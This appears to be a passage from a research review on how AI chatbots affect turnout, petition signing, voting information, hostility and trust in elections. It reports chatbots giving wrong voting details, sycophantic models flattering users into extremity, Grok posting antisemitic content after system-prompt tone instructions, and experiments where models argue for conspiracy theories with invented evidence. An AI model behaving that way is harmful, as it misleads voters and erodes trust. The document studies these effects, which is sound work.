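In Canada and Poland, the models encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and tried not to change how likely everyone else was to vote. The table compares each candidate's supporters after talking with their own side's model and after talking with the opposing model. The Canadian and Polish figures are for models that were free to use facts and adapt to the participant.

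| Supporters of | Opposing model's aim | Difference in voting likelihood (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | Discourage voting | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Trump (US) | Discourage voting | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Carney (Canada) | No change | 0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | No change | 1.6 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | No change | 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
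| Nawrocki (Poland) | No change | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.0 |

Outside the United States, only Trzaskowski's supporters became clearly more likely to say they would vote. But this effect was weaker in all three other versions of the Polish experiment, where the models avoided facts, avoided personalisation or had only brief instructions. The last two differences were statistically significant. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the brief instructions worked better than the full ones. No simple theory of encouragement predicts this pattern, and some of it is probably chance, since the researchers compared many small groups.

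In the Canadian results, Carney supporters who started below 100 rose by 5.4 points after talking to the pro-Carney model, while those who started at 100 fell by 1.2. Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation than encouragement helping hesitant voters and backfiring on committed ones. Some people who choose 100 would have chosen 95 on another day, so when researchers ask them again, their average can only go down. Similarly, some people who gave an unusually low answer at first will give a higher one the second time. Lin and colleagues offer this explanation for the falls among Polish participants who started at 100. By the same reasoning, part of the rise among hesitant voters would have happened without any encouragement.

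In Canada and Poland, the comparison is between people encouraged to vote and people whose conversation did not address turnout, whereas the US gap is between people encouraged to vote and people discouraged from voting. If encouragement alone adds only about a point, as in Canada, discouragement may account for part of the two-point US gap, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

### From opinions to actions

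The best evidence that chatbots can prompt political action, and not only change people's ratings on a scale, comes from petitions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The software assigned each person a real petition on a subject such as voting reform, facial recognition or child poverty. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes to a model that tried to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked to a model about a non-political subject, such as recycling.

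To sign the petition, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition, and submit the form. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition. Participants also gave the petition's organisation 8 pence more from a bonus payment and were 11.3 points more likely to keep a donation with it when they could switch to another charity. In the second experiment, in March 2026, the conversation made people 19.7 points more likely to sign.

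Models and strategies that changed opinions more didn't reliably get more people to sign the petition. The first experiment had 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

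These correlations compare versions of a conversation, not individuals, so they don't show that people signed without becoming more supportive. They are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies in the second experiment also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for changes in opinion to explain.

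The results on factual information support the same conclusion, though, and are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling a model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount. In the second, an informational strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. Signing increased more when the model helped people plan when, where and how they would act (21.2 points) or led them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 points). Letting the model choose among all the strategies worked best.

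The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuasion and mobilisation in campaigns. Similarly, in the US election experiment, voting likelihood rose among a candidate's supporters, while preferences shifted mainly among the candidate's opponents. The petition finding comes from an exploratory analysis, but it held up when the researchers checked whether the limits of the opinion scale had caused it.

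This makes it more plausible that a chatbot could get sympathetic people to vote, including people whose opinions it doesn't change. A study that measured only opinions would miss this effect. The model that changes opinions most in an experiment might not be the best at raising turnout.

However, the petition results can't be used to estimate an effect on voting. Participants signed minutes after the conversation, on the device they were already using, whereas a voter might have to remember the conversation for three weeks, find an identity document and queue after work. In some of the same researchers' comparison of AI with expert persuaders, the effect on new donations was undetectable several months later. The petition participants were also paid to talk to the model, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to have such conversations without paying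 them.

Turnout also has less room to rise in some elections than in others. Few people have signed a given petition before someone asks them to, whereas many supporters of a presidential candidate already intend to vote. A local election with low turnout may be more like a petition in this respect. Neither experiment tested whether people could be discouraged from acting. Most of the petitions supported causes that are more popular on the left, and a conservative cause might produce a different result.

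### How human campaigns raise turnout

Researchers have tested human campaigns by randomly choosing which registered voters a campaign will contact, then checking public records, rather than relying on self-reports, to see who voted. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a canvasser's visit raised turnout by roughly nine percentage points among the people reached. Later canvassing experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Allison Dale and Aaron Strauss found that text-message reminders before the 2006 US elections raised turnout by three percentage points among newly registered voters.

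One of the largest known effects on turnout came from social pressure. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. Turnout in these households was about eight percentage points higher than in the control group. The letter contained very little argument, which fits the finding that information isn't what gets people to sign petitions.

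The rise of 2.4 to 2.6 points in the US chatbot experiment is numerically close to the effect of a text message, but it measures people's own estimates of their chance of voting rather than turnout. If those estimates were accurate, an average rise of 2.4 points would produce 2.4 extra voters for every hundred people. But some people who say they are certain to vote stay at home, and a higher estimate may not change what they do. The field experiments also measured voting days or weeks after the contact, while the chatbot experiment measured intentions straight after the conversation.

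Hackenburg and colleagues compared their chatbots' effects on petition signing with the effects of other methods in earlier randomised experiments, including face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. They found that the chatbots' effects were similar and often larger, but caution that the earlier studies differed a great deal from one another. The comparison suggests that talking to a chatbot can be as effective as human contact at prompting a small political act. To find out whether it can also raise turnout, researchers would have to randomly assign registered voters to a chatbot and then check voting records.

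A campaign can visit or text people who weren't thinking about the election. Users usually start the conversation with a chatbot, so it may mostly reach people who are already interested enough to ask about the election.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

People who do ask often want practical help, and chatbots have made their most obvious mistakes in giving it. US election rules differ between states and often between counties. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out that a voter who gets an answer for the wrong year or state can miss a deadline.

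de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six chatbot models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in June 2026. They put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states to every model, in both English and Spanish, with web search switched on. Analysts compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. About 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate, so roughly one in eight could have misled a voter. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. One in five of DeepSeek's English answers relied on information from past elections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Muse Spark.

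The other 16% of English answers were correct but incomplete or unclear. The researchers leave these out of their figure for misleading answers, which seems too generous. By their own definition, a voter who followed an incomplete answer could skip a required step and have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away at the polls. Up to 29% of the English answers could therefore have caused trouble, though not every omission would matter to every voter.

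These figures probably overstate the national error rate, because the researchers chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or election controversies. They asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They tested every model except Muse Spark through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

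Developers have raised the same objection to other tests. The NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about a third for Anthropic's Claude, a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the test had used the developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had found similar results on Claude's website, which weakens this defence. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

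OpenAI had already announced a different approach in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It planned to show ChatGPT's US users information from Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies election data, when they asked about registration or polling places. Taking dates and locations from a maintained database should prevent many outdated answers, if the chatbot detects such questions and consults the database. Directing voters to their state's official election site would also help. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that fewer than half did this.

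Some published error rates are less alarming than they look. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes The Washington Post's review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. The error rate it gives, nearly 48%, is how often the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, or in about 11% of all attempts. A voter whose chatbot can't find her district knows to look elsewhere, but a wrong district could lead her to research candidates who aren't on her ballot. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, but the study's questions came from the news in general and weren't limited to how to vote.

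These errors probably reached a modest number of people. Wilkins cites a late-October Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. Some of them would have checked the answer elsewhere, and some of the errors would not have stopped anyone from voting.

Chatbots could also raise turnout by giving good practical help. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned study of VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that answers voters' questions using data about their own ballots. The researchers hope to learn whether such tools help people who otherwise lack the information they need to take part.

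### When errors amount to bias

An error about voting isn't by itself evidence of political bias. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024, expert testers rated about half of the answers in an earlier test inaccurate but only a small portion biased. In one inaccurate answer, Meta's Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message. A voter who believed this could lose their vote, but the error favours no party if Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to receive it.

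Errors become evidence of bias when they affect some groups of voters more than others. The clearest example in the 2026 tests is the gap between Spanish and English answers. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of the English ones, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12%. All six models did worse in Spanish. With 900 answers in each language, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It puts Spanish-speaking voters at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Which party it hurts depends on how the affected people would have voted, which varies between states.

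A chatbot that makes errors at the same rate for each party's supporters can still affect one party more. If one party's supporters use it twice as often, they will receive twice as many wrong answers. The effect also depends on the direction of the error. Someone given a deadline that is a week too late may miss the real one and be unable to vote. A deadline that is a week too early may only lead them to act sooner, although they may give up if they think it has passed.

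None of these comparisons shows whether a model treats the two parties' supporters differently. De la Fuente and colleagues gave the models no information about a voter's politics, so their test could not detect such a difference. An audit could look for one with paired prompts that differ only in which party the voter supports. If the true error rates were 12% for one party's supporters and 15% for the other's, auditors would need about 2,000 answers for each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They would also have to check for omissions, because a model could give one party's supporters correct dates but not tell them about early voting.

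## Turning users against opponents or against politics

Antagonising framing is wording that arouses anger or contempt towards opponents, officials, institutions or the user. A model can use it in an accurate answer about almost any issue that annoys voters.

Suppose Marta has been queuing outside her polling station for 50 minutes. She tells a chatbot that the queue has barely moved and asks what is going on. The chatbot could calmly acknowledge that the wait is frustrating and mention common causes, such as too few staff or a broken machine. It could also give her the election office's number and tell her that anyone still in the queue at closing time can vote, if that is the rule where she lives. An antagonising reply could turn her against the other side, all politicians or the chatbot.

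| Reply | Explanation for the queue | Feeling it invites | Next step for Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Probably too few staff or a broken machine | Annoyance at the delay | Stay in the queue and report the problem |
| Against the other side | The challenger's party is happy to see people like her give up | Anger at the challenger and their supporters | Punish them with her vote |
| Against all politicians | Nobody at city hall, from any party, has ever cared about her time | Contempt for everyone on the ballot | None |
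| Against Marta | She had weeks to vote early, and disorganised people always blame others | Irritation or shame | Defend herself |

The calm reply explains an event, while the other three attribute bad motives or bad character to people without evidence and leave out the closing-time rule. These are more reliable signs of manipulation than strong language, because a polite reply can still be contemptuous. A user's anger isn't proof of manipulation either. If the city had closed half its polling stations, an accurate answer might justifiably make Marta furious.

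### From a feeling to a vote

Anger tends to make people want to act against whoever they blame, while contempt and disgust tend to make them want to keep away. If that holds in politics, the three antagonising replies should affect voting differently.

Anger at the challenger's party gives Marta a reason to stay in the queue, because defeating the challenger now matters more to her. The same reply might make someone with no party less likely to vote, if its hostility puts them off. A supporter of the challenger who half believes the reply may go home without voting, which is easier than switching to the mayor.

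Contempt for all politicians makes choosing between them seem pointless, so it probably makes people less likely to vote and more distrustful. But it could raise turnout if one candidate is running against the political class, since people can express their contempt by voting for that candidate.

Insulting Marta has the least predictable effect. She may close the app and think less of the chatbot, or vote partly to prove it wrong. But if she sees the chatbot as a neutral authority, the insult might add to a feeling that the whole system looks down on her.

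### Attack advertising and turnout

Most of the evidence on these paths comes from campaigns run by people. In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994) changed the tone of political advertisements while keeping the pictures and sound otherwise the same. Negative advertisements reduced people's intentions to vote by 5% and weakened political efficacy, the sense that ordinary people can influence politics.

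The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the 1992 US Senate elections. In *Going Negative*, Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) report that turnout averaged 57% of the voting-age population where the campaign was positive, 52.4% where it was mixed and 49.7% where it was negative. After they adjusted for other differences, the gap between positive and negative races fell from 7.3 points to 4.5.

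Other differences between the states may also explain some of the remaining gap. The 12 states with positive campaigns were mostly small and held only 13% of the voting-age population. Comparing only people who voted avoids part of this problem. Where the Senate campaign was positive, 3.3% of those who voted for president skipped the Senate race, compared with 6% where it was negative.

Ansolabehere and Iyengar offer three explanations for how attack ads could lower turnout. Attacks may discourage the target's supporters, which is the only one of the three effects that clearly helps the attacker. They may also put voters off both candidates, or damage people's sense of civic duty and their belief that elections are legitimate.

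Later research did not confirm a general fall in turnout. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 111 studies, with 57 findings on turnout. After adjustments for sample size and measurement error, the average effect was 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect was −0.02 SD on intended turnout (not significant) and 0.03 SD on actual turnout. This difference is another reason to be cautious about the voting intentions measured in chatbot experiments.

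Ansolabehere and colleagues defended their conclusion in 1999, writing that experiments, surveys and aggregate data all supported it. The larger body of evidence makes a general five-point drop in turnout unlikely. But the average effect could also be near zero because attacks prompt some people to vote and discourage others.

Timing may determine whether negativity raises or lowers turnout. Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argues that negativity keeps people at home when it targets the candidate they have already chosen. Earlier in the campaign, the same criticism can help people tell the candidates apart and give them a reason to vote. A later article, *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, reports observational and experimental evidence for both effects. If this is right, an attack on the challenger in the last week shouldn't keep Marta at home,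 but an attack on the mayor or on politicians in general might.

The effect on turnout also seems to depend on the kind of criticism. Kahn and Kenney, in *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?*, found that legitimate criticism in US Senate campaigns was associated with higher turnout, and harsh, irrelevant mudslinging with lower turnout. A chatbot that explains why the mayor's budget failed may affect turnout differently from one that calls the mayor a parasite.

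The effect of negative campaigns on turnout may also depend on party loyalty. Lau and colleagues found signs that these campaigns raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents, but only nine studies addressed this, and the result was not statistically significant. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, a survey experiment on the 2025 Virginia governor's race, was designed to test the same idea.

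Attacks also do little to win votes. In the combined studies, they lowered feelings towards the target by 0.14 SD and towards the attacker by 0.21 SD, and the net effect on vote choice was close to zero. This backlash requires voters to know who is attacking. If a chatbot disparages the challenger, users may blame the chatbot or nobody, since the mayor has said nothing. Attacks by a chatbot could therefore spare a candidate the backlash, though their effect on the target would probably still be small.

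### Incivility and trust

Negative campaigns affect trust more consistently than they affect turnout. Lau and colleagues found that negative campaigns lowered trust in government by 0.07 SD and political efficacy by 0.04 SD. The drop in trust is less than two points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, although it grew as people saw more negative advertisements.

Rudeness can lower trust even when the arguments stay the same. For *The New Videomalaise* (2005), Mutz and Reeves hired actors to play two congressional candidates and filmed civil and uncivil versions of their debates, with identical positions and arguments. In the civil version, the candidates listened to each other and acknowledged good points. In the uncivil one, they interrupted, rolled their eyes and made remarks such as "You're really missing the point".

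In an experiment with 155 people, those who watched 20 minutes of the uncivil version of a debate scored −0.25 on an index of political trust. Those who watched the civil version scored 0.19, and a control group that watched a programme about basketball scored 0.08. Only the uncivil group differed significantly from the control group. Disagreement by itself therefore did not detectably reduce trust, which suggests that a model can criticise politicians without making people distrust politics.

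In an earlier experiment with 67 people, incivility reduced trust most among viewers who avoid arguments in everyday life. Among those who enjoy arguments, the pattern reversed slightly. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that people who choose to watch uncivil programmes may be least affected by them. The same could be true of people who choose an abrasive chatbot.

About a month later, Mutz and Reeves reinterviewed some of the participants by phone and found no remaining difference between the groups. They suspect that repeated exposure could still keep trust low. Viewers also found the uncivil debate more entertaining, so a company that wants to hold people's attention has some incentive to provide hostile content.

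It is uncertain how far these results apply to chatbots. Mutz and Reeves doubt that reading about an argument arouses people as much as watching one, and most conversations with chatbots are in text. But their viewers watched other people argue, whereas a chatbot speaks to the user directly and can refer to the user's own complaints.

### Agreeable chatbots

A chatbot is more likely to fail by joining in with a user's anger than by insulting the user, because a company has little reason to let its chatbot insult customers. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with and flatters users too readily.

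*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a design in which participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view before being randomly assigned to a chatbot. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots, which challenged their beliefs, had the opposite effect.

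People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes to one-sided facts and people's enjoyment to validation. If that is right, removing only the flattery would make a chatbot less enjoyable without making it less polarising.

One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that most of the other party's supporters despise people like her. A chatbot shows her three contemptuous posts, and she takes each one to be twice as likely if her suspicion is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%. But if the chatbot looked for posts that fitted her suspicion, it would have found three whether or not the suspicion was true, so the posts should not have changed her mind.

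*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Feedback that confirmed their guesses made them more confident without bringing them closer to the answer. The result is easier to interpret because the task had nothing to do with politics, so party loyalty could not have affected how people responded.

Someone can hold an extreme opinion, such as wanting every gun banned, without being hostile to people who disagree. The nearest evidence on hostility concerns private quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of messages. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. A model that agrees with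 users might similarly make them more hostile to political opponents, though in a private quarrel the user knows the other person and may want to keep the relationship.

### Grok in July 2025

An instruction to match the user's tone can have much worse results. On 8 July 2025, about two months after its "white genocide" replies, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video, called her a "radical leftist" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Grok then mocked the Jewish surname on the account it had tagged. That account appears to have belonged to someone other than the woman in the video, and what seems to be the same video had been online since 2021.

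NPR linked the posts to an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which xAI had added to Grok's system prompt the previous weekend. xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday, the day of the posts. Four days after the incident, xAI gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). The company said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, and that the underlying language model had not changed.

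xAI tested the instructions to find out which ones had caused the trouble, and blamed three passages that Willison reproduces. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging, like a human's. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok give priority to matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing.

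This explanation comes from the company responsible, and outsiders could not repeat its tests. But it fits the timing and NPR's report that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into some of its worst posts. The weekend's change, which pushed in a similar direction, may also have contributed. Under either explanation, a few sentences were enough to turn a widely used chatbot hostile.

None of the quoted lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes seem to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content from its training text. The line "Reflect the tone" might have been harmless in a thread about gardening, but in a hateful thread it amounted to an instruction to join in, much as a sycophantic chatbot joins in with an angry user. The incident shows how easily a model can produce antagonism, but not whether the posts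 affected readers' votes or trust.

### Conversations that reduced hostility

Chatbots can also make partisans less hostile. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. They first tested whether people would accept such a conversation. On average, participants found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes reflecting on their own death, and three minutes with a chatbot opponent as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes.

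After a ten-minute conversation about environmental policy, 500 Democrats and Republicans rated the other party 4.3 points more warmly on a 100-point scale. That study had no control group. In a later study that had one, Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 among those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who had played a video game.

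The conversations affected behaviour too. Another 1,069 participants chose between three minutes talking with a real member of the other party and three minutes thinking about death, knowing they would have to do whichever they picked. Of those who had chatted with an opposing chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. However, most of the warmth faded in the final study, where the effect fell from 0.46 SD immediately after the conversation to a statistically insignificant 0.05 SD a week later.

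Lira Luttges and colleagues think the conversations worked mainly by correcting false beliefs about the other party, even though the chatbots were far from accurate. On a five-point scale of environmental concern, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the Republican chatbot scored 3.1. The chatbot still helped because Democrats had imagined Republicans as even less concerned. By the same logic, a developer could probably increase hostility with a chatbot that played opponents as more extreme than users already believed.

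In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 participants each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The main outcome was affective polarisation, a person's warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other. It averaged 47.5 points at the start.

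The comparison group talked to a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion. People whose chatbot supported the opposing party but agreed with their opinion ended up 5.3 points less polarised than this group, and people whose chatbot supported their own party but disagreed with their opinion ended up 3.1 points less polarised. A chatbot that differed on both also seemed to reduce polarisation, by 3.0 points, but this result disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position. Every group had a political conversation, so these comparisons can't show whether the chatbot that shared people's party and opinion had made them more hostile. At least four weeks later, the differences in polarisation were gone.

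Polarisation in this study sometimes fell without feelings becoming warmer. People who met an opponent who agreed with them mostly warmed to the other party, but those who met a member of their own party who disagreed with them mostly cooled towards their own side. A chatbot that aroused contempt for all politicians could also lower the polarisation score, provided that users' feelings cooled more towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers therefore need to report feelings towards each party separately.

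Participants were most satisfied with the fellow partisan who agreed with them, which matches Rathje and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Users may therefore not seek out the conversations that reduce hostility, and a company that trains its models on user ratings could discourage such conversations.

### An experiment on antagonism and turnout

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a deliberately antagonising chatbot changes turnout. One strategy in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues comes fairly close. It used vivid images and descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage, though it didn't try to make people despise anyone. Like the other strategies, it got more people to sign, so outrage can evidently accompany political action.

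*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) may show how a chatbot could provoke a user directly. Participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party, and in the debate version a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 persistently tried to win the argument. The study was about attitudes towards the other group, though, and an opponent can be stubborn but respectful.

A direct test would randomly assign registered voters to one of five conversations before a local election: a calm political one, one for each type of antagonism, and one about something other than politics. The four political versions would contain the same facts, so that any difference in their effects came from the framing. Half the participants would have their conversation early in the campaign and half in its final week, to test Krupnikov's argument about timing. The researchers would record each person's party and preferred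 candidate before the conversation, measure anger, contempt, disgust and trust in institutions after it, and check voting records after the election.

If 40% of the control group voted, the test would need about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in turnout, and about 9,500 per group for a two-point change. It would raise an ethical problem, since a successful experiment might keep people from voting in a real election.

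A safer version could have participants vote on which of two local charities receives $10,000, after a conversation in which the model attacked one charity, both charities or the participant. They would have to return to the website the next day to vote, so abstaining would be easy. This would show whether antagonism can change turnout, but the result might not hold for elections, because few people feel as strongly about a charity as they do about a party.

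## Raising and lowering trust in elections and institutions

Incivility can lower trust in politics, but a polite chatbot can also lower it through the facts it selects about an institution and how it connects them. It can mention a real anomaly without the explanation, or describe one institution's failures at length and omit another's. It can also imply wrongdoing without alleging any, or present a single failure as typical of the whole system.

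### A delayed vote count

Suppose officials in Marta's city count 40,000 votes cast in person on election night. The mayor wins 52% of them and leads by 1,600. Officials then start counting 10,000 postal ballots, which the law forbids them to open before the polls close. A scanner jams, and counting stops for two hours. When it resumes, the challenger gets 60% of the postal votes, a margin of 2,000, and wins the election by 400 votes.

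Marta goes to bed with the mayor ahead and wakes up to find the challenger has won. She asks a chatbot what happened. An answer that lowers her trust might read:

> The mayor was 1,600 votes ahead when counting stopped for two hours in the middle of the night. After it resumed, the lead disappeared, and the challenger finished 400 votes ahead. Four years ago, the same election office had to correct the results from one district. Many residents are asking what happened during those two hours. With elections run like this, it is hard to know which results to believe.

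Every factual statement in this answer could be true, but the answer leaves out the postal ballots and the jammed scanner, which explain the whole sequence. It mentions the office's old mistake but not that the office found the mistake itself, or that the mayor's campaign alleged fraud that year and withdrew the claim for lack of evidence. The sentence about residents could lead Marta to suspect tampering, but it contains no specific claim she could check. The last sentence extends that suspicion from one night in one city to elections in general.

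If postal voters favour the challenger, the mayor's lead would have disappeared with or without fraud, so the reversal shouldn't change Marta's estimate of how likely fraud is. A fair answer would include the order of counting, whether observers from both parties stayed in the room, and why counting stopped, or the fact that nobody knows yet.

Maricopa County had ballot printing errors during Arizona's 2022 election for governor. The Republican candidate, Kari Lake, and her allies falsely claimed that the errors were part of a conspiracy to suppress votes from conservative areas (Carey et al., 2024).

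A delay in election results can lower trust even if nobody slants the explanation. A 2024 study by Mackenzie Lockhart and others, cited in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), found that voters distrust delayed results and that informational videos can reduce this distrust.

### Distrust and criticism

Trust in an institution should depend on the evidence about it, so an answer that lowers trust isn't necessarily bad. If the election office had lost 300 ballots, Marta should trust it less, and a chatbot that omitted the loss would mislead her in the office's favour. A government could bias a model this way to make a rigged election look legitimate.

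Justified criticism includes what went wrong, how many people it affected and whether anyone corrected it. It applies the same standard to other institutions, and its conclusions are proportionate to the failure. For example, the loss of 300 ballots is a reason to criticise an election office whether the race was decided by 200 votes or 20,000, but it is a good reason to doubt the result only in the first case.

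Distrust is unwarranted when it exceeds what the evidence supports. One way to check whether an answer encourages unwarranted distrust is to ask whether a chatbot could have written the same thing about an honest count. It could have written the answer about the two-hour pause, because scanners jam in honest elections too.

Models can sometimes distinguish true conspiracy theories from false ones. The Los Angeles Times article *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. The chatbot reduced belief in false theories, including ones about fraud in the 2020 election, but not in true ones such as MK-Ultra, a covert CIA project.

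### Fraud claims from politicians

Politicians can lower trust in elections without AI, so their effect is a useful benchmark for that of a biased model. After the 2018 US midterms, *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) showed 4,283 Americans a series of tweets. Some saw non-political tweets, and others saw real tweets in which prominent Republicans made unfounded claims of voter fraud.

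Four tweets about election fraud lowered confidence in elections by 0.15 SD and eight lowered it by 0.17 SD, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The drop was concentrated among Republicans, whose confidence fell by 0.27 SD after eight tweets. The researchers found almost no sign that the tweets reduced support for democracy itself.

Another group saw four fraud tweets and then four tweets from news organisations that corrected them. Confidence in this group was still 0.09 SD lower than among people who saw only non-political tweets. The corrections may have reversed about a third of the drop caused by the fraud tweets, but this improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. The corrections made hardly any difference among Republicans.

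These corrections were short, and they came from mainstream outlets that many Republicans distrust. A chatbot can respond to the specific claim a person believes, in as much detail as the person is willing to read. That could make it more effective than a tweet at either correcting or spreading a rumour.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories, using four studies with 3,996 US adults. An earlier version was titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25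 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for or against the theory.

The theories included a plot to kill John F. Kennedy and the idea that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. An automated fact-check rated 91% of participants' theories false and 2% true, so when a model raised people's belief, it nearly always made them less accurate. The models were allowed to invent evidence, except in the version told to stay truthful.

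| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to stay truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to stay truthful, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at refuting it. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, with or without its standard safeguards. But refutation produced large changes in belief more often. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

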